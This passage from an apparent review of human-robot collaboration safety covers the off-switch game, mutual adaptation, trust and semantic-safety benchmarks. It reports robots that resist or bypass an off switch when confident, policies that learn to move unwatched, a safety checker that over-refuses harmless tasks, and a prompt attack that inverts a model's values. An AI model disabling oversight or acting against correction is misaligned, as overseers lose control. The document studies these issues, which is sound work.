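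The participants were volunteers from the researchers' own institute. The researchers excluded four people who gave no feedback, although silence is an important result when a robot depends on volunteered feedback. Someone may say nothing because they feel safe, or because they are too busy to complain. No robot learned from the ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that volunteered feedback makes a robot behave more safely.

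Coroiu and colleagues found no credible difference in mental workload between the groups, but the interval was wide enough to allow for a real one. Their prompts also came on a fixed schedule, which is a crude way to ask for help. With conformal methods, the robot asks when it has a reason to, but the experiment did not test this. For now, a robot that prompts people should probably also give them a button they can press at any time.

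### Would a robot let someone switch it off?

Supervision works only if the robot accepts it. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, in the limited sense that it would collect less reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether the robot still has this reason if it is trying to maximise the person's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is, as in the cooperative game from the previous section.

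The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. It can act at once and bypass the switch, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can press the switch or let it go ahead. The payoffs are the same for both:

| Robot's move | Person presses the switch | Person lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

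Suppose a robot arm could clear a half-finished assembly off a bench. It estimates a 60% chance that this would help, worth 4, and a 40% chance that it would ruin the work, worth −5. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case it is and decides correctly, leaving the off switch alone and waiting for the decision is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, which is 2.0 more than acting at once, because the person blocks the harmful case.

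Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two moves, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The result depends on the robot treating the person's decision as information. If the robot modelled the switch as a random event, like a power cut, waiting in the example would be worth 0.4 times the chance of no power cut, so the robot would do better to act at once.

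### When the person is wrong

People sometimes press the switch by mistake or fail to press it in time. If the person in the example decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 2.4 − 4.4e. Waiting is better than acting at once if e is below about 45%, so an uncertain robot should defer even to a supervisor who often makes mistakes.

The margin for human error shrinks as the robot learns. Suppose that after months of work it is 95% sure that clearing the bench helps. Acting at once is now worth 3.55 and waiting is worth 3.8 − 4.05e, where e is the person's error rate, so the robot should wait only if e is below about 6%. With a supervisor who errs 10% of the time, the new robot waits but the experienced one bypasses the switch. A completely certain robot would have reason to wait only if the person never made a mistake.

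Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is how steeply that probability rises as U increases, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions respond to what is at stake. The second is the price of being overruled. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that neither the normal distribution nor the model of human error behind such calculations is usually realistic. It solves the game for any belief and any pattern of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. This makes the analysis more general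 but leaves the conflict between the robot's confidence and the person's errors in place.

Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. In the original paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. Designers also can't solve the problem by making every robot very uncertain. In simulations of the game, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness grew when it had more actions to choose from.

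The game also leaves out other ways of learning. If the robot can find out what the person wants from another source, it may do best to disable the switch, learn the answer and then decide for itself. Once it has learned everything the person can teach it, its incentive to defer may disappear. Later work such as *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites this "problem of fully updated deference".

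### When the robot's model is wrong

If the experienced robot's 95% confidence is accurate, bypassing a supervisor who errs 10% of the time serves that supervisor's interests, even if it looks alarming. A more serious concern is that the 95% may be wrong. The robot in the previous section that considered only a cup's height became almost certain that its owner wanted the cup low, when the owner wanted it away from a laptop. In the off-switch game, such a robot would dismiss the owner's decision to press the switch as a mistake.

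*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Milli and colleagues, compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate the person's preferences and then acts on that estimate. With a perfect model of what people care about, the second robot can always do better, because it can overrule mistaken orders. If its model lacks a feature that matters, it disobeys more than it should. If its model includes extra, irrelevant features, it becomes more obedient but still achieves more for the person than the robot that follows every order. The paper therefore recommends giving the robot a model that is too complex rather than too simple.

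It also proposes a test for features missing from the robot's model. After a single order, a robot with an adequate model can nearly always find preferences under which that order was right, so it should nearly always obey. If the robot's estimate of those preferences favors refusing the first order, the model probably lacks something, and the robot should obey until someone has corrected the model. The test is easy to run, but it can't detect a feature that doesn't affect the early orders. For example, the robot will already have passed the test if the laptop first appears on the table months later.

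For an ordinary robot arm, engineers can settle part of this debate by keeping the emergency stop, like other safety functions, outside the learned policy's control. The robot then has to stop when someone presses it, whatever it estimates the person wants. It can still use that estimate to decide whether to follow orders such as "go faster", where obeying may be dangerous. But the emergency stop protects people only if somebody presses it in time. A policy that loses reward each time someone stops it could still learn to move when nobody is watching, or too fast for anyone to react.

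## What happens when the person and the robot adapt to each other?

A robot can adapt to its supervisor, for example by learning to move when nobody is watching. People also adapt to the robot, learning where its arm tends to be, when they can reach past it, and how hard to pull on a part before its gripper opens. Each side's best action then depends on the other's current habits, which keep changing.

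Mutual adaptation breaks an assumption behind many of the methods described so far. A Markov decision process assumes that T, the probability of each next state, stays the same while the robot learns. When the robot works with a person, T depends partly on what that person tends to do. If the person's habits change, T changes too, and data collected before the change no longer describe the person's behavior accurately.

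### Who moves first?

Suppose a robot and a fitter can hand over a bolt in two ways. The robot can hold the bolt out and let the fitter reach for it, or the fitter can hold out a hand and let the robot come to it. Both conventions work, but only if both partners use the same one. In this invented example, a handover is worth 1 to the team, a stall is worth 0 and a collision costs 2:

| | Fitter moves first | Fitter waits |
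|---|---|---|
| Robot moves first | −2 (collision) | 1 (handover) |
| Robot waits | 1 (handover) | 0 (stall) |

If the fitter moves first with probability p, the robot's average reward is 1 − 3p if it moves first and p if it waits. It should therefore move first only if p is below 25%. The same calculation applies to the fitter. If each thinks the other is equally likely to move or wait, both sensibly wait and nothing happens. If the robot has learned from people who wait, and the fitter is used to a robot that waits, both reasonably move and they collide.

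Learning doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose both partners change their habit after every failed handover. After a collision both wait, and after the resulting stall both move. They can repeat this indefinitely, like two people trying to pass in a corridor. If only one of them changes, the next handover succeeds. If each changes with probability one half, they need two more attempts on average. A robot that adapts as quickly as possible may therefore be a worse partner than one that sometimes keeps its habit and lets the person adapt.

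A shield would turn many of these collisions into stalls. That protects the fitter's hand but still leaves the pair without a working convention.

### Practising with copies of itself

Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, where an agent practises against copies of itself. This has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why the same method prepares an agent badly for teamwork. An agent trained this way expects its partner to play as well as it does. In one of their examples of a competitive game, the agent expects a score of 3 but gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative example, the agent counts on its partner to help it reach 8, but they get 1 because the partner makes a mistake.

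Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it in a dish, and both receive the same reward. The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of agents that practised together. They also recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen layout. They used half of these recordings to build a model that imitated human play, and trained another agent to play with it. They used the other half to build a separate simulated person for testing the agents.

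Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent, in five kitchens. The agent that had practised with the human model did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The gap was smaller than in tests with simulated people. Carroll and colleagues suspect this was because real people worked out how to get the agents to perform well.

Their informal observations support that explanation. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and they kept colliding with people going the other way until those people yielded. In a cramped kitchen, the agents kept to one route to the serving counter even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to stay clear. The agent trained with the human model could lead or follow, depending on what it was carrying.

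The team's score does not fully reflect this burden, because the score rises when a person learns to dodge an agent that does not give way. Dodging takes only a moment in a game, but if a worker beside a real robot arm adapted in the same way, safety would depend partly on the worker's reflexes.

### Practising with strangers

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, developed Fictitious Co-Play, the method that Gu and colleagues discuss. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play. Each agent started from different random values, so the agents could settle on different conventions, such as whether to pass an oncoming partner on the left or the right. The researchers saved each agent at the beginning, middle and end of its training to get partners with different levels of skill. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent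 to work with them.

In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games of Overcooked with various agents. Teams with the new agent delivered more dishes than teams with any other type of agent, including one trained with a model of human play, and people preferred the new agent. The model of human play was weak, though, because the researchers had recorded only five games per kitchen and used half the data for testing. The result therefore shows only that variety can replace a small amount of human data.

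Training with unskilled partners mattered most. In simulation, the new agent averaged 10.6 deliveries per game with a stand-in for a human player, but only 4.7 when it had trained without half-trained and untrained partners. With a partner that acted at random, removing those partners from training reduced the average from 8.6 to 1.0. For a robot that will work with trainees, practice with clumsy partners seems at least as important as practice with expert ones.

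Practice with varied partners does not replace learning people's preferences. The agents in such a population differ in how they do the job, but they all pursue the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which onion soup is the efficient choice, but the person dislikes onions and collects tomatoes. In this example, an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play spoils the person's tomato soup.

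Random starting values may also produce too few conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents a method that deliberately trains agents to use different conventions. In its study in the ring-shaped kitchen, only the agent trained on these conventions scored higher with people than an expert human partner did. The ordinary self-play convention worked well in only half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered.

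Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Their agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's move. In games with 73 people, it scored higher than all five earlier methods, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in the two kitchens used in these games, whereas four of the other methods had.

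The same researchers tested agents in 100 new kitchens with unfamiliar AI partners. Agents trained with varied partners in a single kitchen failed. Training only on varied surroundings was not enough either. In a simpler game where two players had to meet at the same place, an agent trained this way scored about half as much as the new agent when both the partner and the layout were unfamiliar.

These results strongly support variety, but they are weaker evidence about mutual adaptation. Strouse and Zhang and their colleagues froze the training partners, and the human model that Carroll and colleagues used didn't learn either. Their agents therefore practised reading a partner's habits, but not dealing with a partner who changes those habits in response. The games with people were also short, so nobody had weeks to get used to an agent.

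### Following a person who changes their mind

A physical robot can cope with a changing partner by continually estimating what that partner is doing. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, did this with an arm that helps assemble parts. The person lines up two pieces and the arm pushes them together. The robot tracks which pair the person is working on, and whether they want to work independently or guide the arm by hand after something goes wrong.

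Its model allows the person to change their mind. At each update, the person keeps the same intention with probability κ and switches to each of the m − 1 alternatives with probability (1 − κ)/(m − 1). This matters more the longer the robot has been certain of one intention. For example, suppose there are three pairs of parts, and the robot is 99% sure that the person is working on pair A when it sees a movement that is 20 times more likely if they are working on pair B. If the robot assumes that intentions never change, its estimate for B rises from 0.5% to only 9%. With κ = 0.9, it rises to 53%.

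The robot also checks its own guesses. If it reaches towards someone to offer manual guidance and they don't want the guidance, it goes back to working independently. In the user study, Huang and colleagues report greater trust and better adaptation than with the comparison systems.

However, their model assumes that the person chooses goals independently of what the robot does. This is reasonable when the person leads the assembly, but it would fail if a fitter started leaving the awkward pairs until last because the arm handles them badly. The robot would follow the new order correctly without learning that its own poor handling had caused the change.

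### Praise depends on what the robot did before

People also adapt as teachers. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. After each step, the workers moved a slider between −50, for punishment, and 50, for praise. In the first two rounds, some dogs walked straight through the green squares, some took a needlessly long detour and some took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the long detour.

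For the same first step of that detour, people gave an average of 9.8 to dogs that had previously walked through the green squares, but −10.8 to dogs that had previously taken the best route.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people roughly score an action by its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action a in state s is Q(s, a) − V(s). Q(s, a) is the expected future reward if the learner takes that action and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected future reward if it follows that policy from the start. If, to use invented values, crossing the green squares is worth 2, the detour 5 and the best route 8, the detour has an advantage of 3 for a bad dog that currently crosses the squares and −3 for a good dog that already takes the best route. An action's advantage shrinks to zero as the learner adopts it, which fits the finding that trainers give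 less feedback over time.

The formula doesn't fit all the results. Dogs that had taken the detour all along should have scored zero for repeating it, but they received −18.3 on average. People seem to judge a learner against what they want from it as well as its past behaviour, and they may lose patience if it doesn't improve.

The researchers built a learning algorithm, COACH, on this idea and used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, while people typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after an event. The algorithm therefore had to credit a trainer's feedback to actions the robot had taken roughly 6 to 24 decisions earlier.

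Praise for an improvement is risky feedback on safety. Suppose a robot arm used to pass 20 centimetres from a worker's face and now passes at 40. The worker may praise the change while still wanting 60. If the robot treats the praise as approval of 40 centimetres, it will stop increasing the distance. It would do better to treat the praise as a sign that the change was in the right direction, and to ask separately whether the distance is acceptable.

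### Helping too early

A robot that helps without being told has to judge when the person is ready. *Learning to Assist* studies this problem in vision-language-action models, which usually predict a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, instead of one movement at a time. In its experiments, each chunk covered 16 movements, or 1.6 seconds at the speed of the demonstrations.

The demonstrations can teach the model to start a handover before anyone has asked for one. Suppose a camera image shows the robot holding a screwdriver while the person is still working. Half a second later, the person holds out a hand, and the operator controlling the robot moves the screwdriver towards it. The chunk paired with the first image contains half a second of waiting and about a second of movement, so the model can learn to start a handover from an image of the person still working. Xu, Li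 and colleagues call this action leakage. In terms of the earlier example, the robot moves first with a person who expects it to wait.

Adding more examples of waiting makes false starts less likely but doesn't remove their cause. One remedy is for the robot to carry out only the first few movements of each chunk before looking again and predicting a new one. But frequent replanning makes the robot jerky and slow to commit to helping.

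The other remedy, which the researchers call steering, lets the robot carry out more of each chunk. A program finds the positions where the robot usually waited in the demonstrations. When the robot is near one of them, the model generates 16 candidate chunks and the program favours those that stay near that position. It also pulls the chosen movement back towards that position, unless the candidates clearly indicate that it is time to leave.

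To test steering, the researchers left the robot holding an object for five minutes beside someone who kept their hands on the table. The robot made an average of 2.8 premature handovers per trial when it carried out whole chunks, and none with steering. In a separate comparison on the radio assembly task, steering lengthened the robot's average reaction time from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds.

Sixteen people then assembled a radio twice, once with a robot that replanned after every 4 movements and once with a steered robot that replanned after every 12. The steered robot finished sooner and had fewer failures that required someone to reset it, but it made more mistakes that it could correct itself, such as having to grasp an object again. Eleven participants preferred it, mostly because it was smoother and faster.

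The steered robot also bumped people's outstretched hands more often, about eight times in the 16 sessions, compared with once for the other robot. Nobody was hurt, and most bumps were light. Many happened when people held their hand higher than the demonstrators had, or near the edge of the camera's view. The researchers attribute the difference to less frequent replanning. The steered robot made 12 movements before replanning, which took 0.8 seconds at the speed used in the study, while the other robot made 4, which took less than 0.3 seconds. The person's hand therefore had more time to move before the steered robot could adjust.

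The study compared two remedies with each other but not with a robot that had neither, so it doesn't measure how much steering helps people. It does show that fixing one timing problem can worsen another. A shield that checks for contact every few milliseconds would not depend on how often the policy replans.

With only 20 demonstrations of the radio task, the model made no errors in handling objects, but it needed up to 60 to learn handovers reliably. The researchers suspect that its earlier training included plenty of object handling but no collaboration with people. This suggests that developers should spend their effort on teaching handovers.

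### Trust can rise without better performance

How closely people watch a robot depends partly on how much they trust it. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe trust as a willingness to rely on a robot despite uncertainty and risk. People who trust a robot too little check everything it does or stop using it, while people who trust it too much (over-trust) rely on it in situations it can't handle.

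Heron and Lau asked people to solve puzzles with a small talking robot that ran without hidden human control. A neutral version answered questions and gave basic guidance. A responsive version also offered help and encouragement when it inferred that someone was struggling. On a 100-point scale, people gave the responsive robot an average trust score of 67 and the neutral one 39. Their accuracy on the puzzles was 66% with the responsive robot and 60% with the neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

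Those figures come from 24 sessions, because the researchers excluded five in which the robot failed to understand most of what the person said. When they included all 29, the estimated effect on trust fell by about half, and its 95% credible interval ran from −2 to 17 points. The responsive robot may have deserved some of the extra trust, since it gave helpful guidance more often. But 36% of its turns contained encouragement, which doesn't show whether its advice is correct, so developers who judge a robot by trust alone could easily reward it for being pleasant.

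The same caution applies to robots that estimate trust from how people move. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm helped people mix chemicals. The robot varied its speed, its distance from the person and how high it moved near their head, and people chose which of two movements made them trust it more. A model predicted these choices with 84% accuracy from measurements such as where people looked and how quickly they reacted.

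A preference between two movements doesn't show whether someone trusts the robot too much. If the robot chose whatever raised the model's estimate of trust, it might make people less watchful without becoming safer. It would be better to compare estimated trust with the robot's measured reliability, and have the robot slow down or warn people when trust is too high for the task.

### When an update makes old trust dangerous

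A person who trusts a robot the right amount can trust it too much after an update. In a software experiment, Bansal and colleagues showed that a more accurate adviser can make a team perform worse if it makes unfamiliar errors; with a physical robot, such errors can also injure someone.

Suppose a robot arm makes 1,000 handovers a month and lets go too early in 20 of them, always with heavy parts. The fitter knows this, supports heavy parts with both hands and catches 18 of the 20. An update then cuts the early releases to 10 a month, but they now happen with blades, which the fitter has always taken without looking. The robot is twice as reliable, but the number of failures the fitter is unprepared for has risen from 2 to 10.

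The fitter has no reason to become more careful until the first blade falls. If the arm drops one blade in 50, an average of 49 safe handovers will reinforce the old habit before the first failure. Over-trust like this may last until someone gets hurt. Excessive distrust is also slow to correct, because someone who avoids the robot never sees that it has improved, but that mistake mainly wastes time.

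Developers can reduce this danger by testing each update on the cases where people have learned to rely on the robot, as well as checking its average performance. They can also group changes into occasional updates, tell people which behaviour has changed and run the robot more slowly until people have practised with it. Grouping the changes keeps the robot stable between updates, which also helps with the problem of the person and the robot changing at once.

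### Showing what the robot will do next

A person doesn't have to guess a robot's new habits if the robot makes its intentions clear. In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues that used a scout game, explanations helped people estimate what the robots believed. A worker with both hands full may need something quicker to understand than an explanation.

A robot's movement can signal what it is about to do. Campagna and colleagues distinguish predictability from legibility, which is how clearly part of a movement shows where the arm is going. They measure predictability by smoothness and legibility by curvature, scoring straighter paths as more legible. But straighter paths may not always be more legible. If two trays stand side by side, a straight path to the left one looks at first much like a straight path to the right one, while a path that swings left early makes the target clear. Smoothness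 can also mislead. Participants in *Learning to Assist* liked the smoother robot, even though it bumped more hands.

Designers can also display the robot's plans. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), a separate program predicts the AI cook's next moves in Overcooked and draws them as a row of arrows and icons on the person's screen. A similar display could project a robot arm's next movements onto a workbench. The person would see whether the robot was about to move first, which they couldn't tell in the handover example.

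People must be able to understand the signal without special training. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned the card game Hanabi together and used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner could play their newest card. This worked between the agents, but a person would not have guessed the meaning. A display of predicted moves avoids that problem, but developers have to update the predictor whenever the policy changes. If they retrain the robot without retraining the predictor, the arrows will show what the robot would have done before, and people who trust them may reach into its path.

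## How does a robot recognise dangers that are not collisions?

A robot can leave a hot pan at the edge of a table even if its partner can foresee its every movement. Suppose it carries the pan slowly, keeps two metres from everyone, sets the pan down gently and leaves. A shield would allow all of those movements, but ten minutes later a child could reach up and pull the handle. The robot could also store bleach beside the cooking oil without going near anyone, or offer someone a knife blade first at a speed well within the contact limits.

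Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use "semantic safety" for the common-sense rules that prevent harm other than collisions. For example, a robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. The danger depends on what the objects are and who is there, and the same action may be right in one context and wrong in another. A demolition robot may have good reason to cut through a table leg with a chainsaw, but a robot butler clearing the dinner table does not.

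An integrator can list the hazards of a fixed program, but not those of a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language. In a kitchen with 100 objects and 30 places to keep them, there are 3,000 ways to put one object away and 148,500 ways to put two in the same place. Most are harmless, but nobody will check them all to find the dangerous ones, such as storing bleach with oil. Developers have therefore turned to language models to judge cases nobody has listed, because these models were trained on text that describes many household accidents.

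To protect a child from a hot pan, a robot must judge that a hot pan within a child's reach is dangerous, notice through its camera that a particular pan is hot and that a child is in the room, and move the pan without spilling it. Many evaluations test one of these abilities and report the result as "safety", although a robot can have one without the others.

### Rules that a model checks before the robot acts

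Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the robot a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. Before the robot acts, a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, receives the rules, a camera image, a description of the robot's job and the proposed instruction, and checks whether the instruction breaks a rule. In one example, the instruction is for a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model flags a violation, cites the rule about fire and electricity, and suggests turning the stove off first.

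To test such a checker, researchers need many dangerous scenes, which they can't safely stage. The ASIMOV benchmark uses generated scenes. One part starts with real pictures of homes and offices. A model proposes a change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edits the picture to match. The model then writes several contexts for the new picture, with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each, and rules against the undesirable ones. Another part turns American hospital reports into short scenes. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the instruction is not to use the guard.

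The benchmark contains about 2.9 million instructions, but most are for training, and only 1,140 have human labels. People labelled each of these by whether it was undesirable, which is broader than whether following it would injure someone. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that match people's.

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6% without any rules, 85.1% with Asimov's three laws, and 87.7% with a set of 128 rules that a model had written and repeatedly amended. Some of this small gain may come from how the question was worded, because the model without rules had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable.

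The paper's best overall score, 84.3%, is lower because it averages the ordinary test with a hostile one. The hostile test used a prompt instructing the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution. The model scored 33.6% without rules and 80.9% with the 128 amended ones. Specific rules help here because they leave less to the model's judgement. Even a model with bad values can detect that an instruction breaks a rule against leaving a fenced area. On this evidence, written rules make much more difference when a prompt has corrupted the model's values than under ordinary conditions.

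The 128 amended rules, however, run to almost 300,000 characters, which slows the model down and is more than most people would read before approving them. A set of 32 rules, at about 12,500 characters, had an average within two points of the longer set's.

Developers can put the rules in the planning model's own prompt or have a separate module check each action, and *RoboSafe* (2025) compares safeguards of both kinds. Sermanet and colleagues tested a separate checker on seven driving commands, such as hitting a pedestrian, from a model that an attacker had already tricked. The checker caught five when given a version of Asimov's laws and all seven when given one generated set of rules. It also caught all seven with no rules, once its prompt asked it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real. Seven cases are too few to settle much, but having a separate checker seems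 to have mattered more than the rules.

The checker also made mistakes that few people would make. In a live video call, it correctly stopped a user from using a knife on a hand, but in another session it objected to cutting a banana because the rules protected fragile items. It also refused to let someone cut an egg because it counted the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues treat the egg as a moral question on which people disagree, so someone at each site would have to decide how the rules apply to it.

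### Models that know better and still obey

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt et al., 2024) tests for direct discrimination when a language model makes decisions about people for a robot, in tasks such as rescue, home assistance, and choosing a facial expression or a distance from someone. It also assesses how models handle unsafe requests. If a robot reaches some groups of people later in a rescue, people could die even though the robot never exceeds a force limit.

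The paper also cites an earlier study in which a robotics program identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of other people. If a robot relied on such a program to decide when to stop, the bias would also be a collision hazard.

Other tests show that models may carry out a task even though they can recognise its dangers. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several of these tests. In SafeAgentBench, a set of 750 simulated household tasks from 2024, agents refused only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. In AGENTSAFE, from 2025, even models that were good at perceiving hazards almost never refused. One likely reason is that an instruction prompts the model to look for a way to carry out the task, rather than for danger, as a question about danger would. In a third benchmark, IS-Bench, asking agents to think about safety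 first made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

The 2026 scores below suggest that the newest models follow safety instructions much better. But those scores measure only physical limits and distance from people, so they don't show whether newer models still treat some people worse than others.

### Reading about a hazard and seeing one

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., September 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which has separate tests for text, video and images. Five people rated each written scene and each video, and the researchers discarded cases where the raters disagreed too much. This makes the scores more reliable but removes arguable cases like the egg.

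| What the model had to do | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scene | 319 | 92.3% correct, averaged over three leading models |
| Say how an action would change the risk in a written scene | 319 | 74% correct for the top models |
| Recognise the risk in a generated video | 287 | Below the text score by 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5 |
| Point only to objects that the robot's limits allow | 164 | Limits violated in 38.6–75% of cases |

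The models were therefore best at the task that least resembles a robot's work. A robot has to see that a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth, rather than read it in a written description, and predict what its own action will do.

The robot also has to act in time. For each video, models estimated the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates were off by 0.75 seconds on average, and were within half a second of people's answers in 56% of videos. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in 0.75 seconds, so a warning that late could come after the person has reached the hazard.

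The test of physical limits was the hardest. A typical prompt stated that each of the robot's arms could lift 10 kg and both together 20 kg, and asked the model to point to the items it could handle, so the model had to estimate weights from a picture. The leading models did worst on limits that depended on the shape and type of the gripper. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 such examples, with a penalty for pointing at a forbidden object, and it broke fewer limits than any other model they tested. Such a large gain from few examples suggests that models had seen little of this kind of problem, a gap that developers can fill.

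All these tests require an answer rather than a movement. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that yes-or-no judgements don't show whether a model understands a hazard and decides safely. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that follow a longer sequence. The sequences matter for the hot pan, because putting it down is harmless if the robot comes back for it before the child arrives.

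### Training caution into the movements

A written rule affects a vision-language-action model only if another program blocks or changes the movements the model produces. Developers mostly train these models to copy demonstrations and judge them by how often they finish the task, which can miss unsafe behaviour. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that, in simulation, tabletop policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time behaved unsafely in 18–28% of episodes. In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful attempts broke at least one safety condition. For example, a robot can put a coffee pot on the burner but knock something over on the way. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) counts safe and unsafe successes separately. All 13 agents it tested, including robot models in simulation and agents that use websites and phones, had trouble completing tasks safely.

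SafeVLA, an early attempt to train safety into a vision-language-action model, uses constrained learning, which maximises reward while keeping the average level of unsafe behaviour within a limit. *VLSA* (2025) argues that methods like SafeVLA usually treat safety as a penalty to weigh against reward, and that nothing enforces the limit once the robot is at work.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to avoid weighing safety against reward. It trains a safety critic to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. While the critic estimates that it can, training maximises reward. When the robot is close to losing that ability, training ignores reward and teaches it to recover. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, the paper reports 57% less safety cost on average and a success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's. This suggests that greater safety need not make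 the robot less useful. Unlike the shields described earlier, the method doesn't prove each movement safe, because it relies on a learned estimate.

The hardest part of teaching a robot about hazards other than collisions is deciding what to penalise. A simulator can detect that the arm hit a shelf, but it has no built-in measure of whether bleach belongs next to food. *ShieldVLA* uses a vision-language model to score the robot's behaviour against a written rubric, so people don't have to label every step. The robot therefore learns about only the hazards that the model detects. If the model misses the steam rising from a pan, as the video results suggest it might, the robot will be trained as if the pan were cold.

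*SafeDojo* (2026) trains the robot inside a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would show after each action. This avoids the expense and danger of physical trials, which the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists among the obstacles to training vision-language-action models by feedback. But the safety cost in *SafeDojo* is a predicted risk of collision, so this training doesn't teach the robot about dangers such as allergies or bleach.

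### Giving the shield something to enforce

The third approach, used in *VLSA*, adds a layer that checks or corrects the robot's movements without retraining the model. But such a layer works with positions, speeds and forces, so another program has to translate the meaning of a scene into those terms.

For the hot pan, a vision-language model might mark the outer 20 centimetres of the table as forbidden for as long as the robot holds something hot. The shield could reliably keep the pan out of that strip. If the model fails to identify the pan as hot, it marks nothing and the shield lets the robot put the pan anywhere. If the model measures the strip to the middle of the pan and leaves out the handle, the shield will reliably enforce the wrong limit.

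Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, describe how a program might turn an instruction such as "do not exceed 5 N on cable" into a formal limit. They also report that, in complex physical situations, current models still misjudge which force, region or tolerance an instruction refers to. This is partly because detailed recordings of failures and near misses are scarce.

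*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered design of this kind, in which the model reasons about safety before acting and triggers lower-level systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed. People can read written rules and change them in an afternoon, so they are the best place to list a household's allergies. Training is the only one of the three approaches that teaches the robot to move more carefully, but enforcing a limit at every moment requires a shield. A robot that handles hot pans near children probably needs all three, and its makers would still have to test whether the model gives the shield the right limit.

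### What robots have done near people

In July 2026, Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2 (the letters stand for "embodied reasoning"), a model that watches video, plans a task and passes each step to a vision-language-action model. Google published its safety scores in a chart. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post for a company that sells customer-service software, gives these figures from it:

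| Model | Followed safety instructions | Human proximity test (1 metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

If the figures are right, Google's robotics models went from following fewer than half of the safety instructions to following nearly all of them in about four months. The two general-purpose models also did well, so the weakness that Jindal and colleagues found in 2025 may be disappearing quickly. But Google was testing its own models, and three of the four scored lower on proximity than on following instructions.

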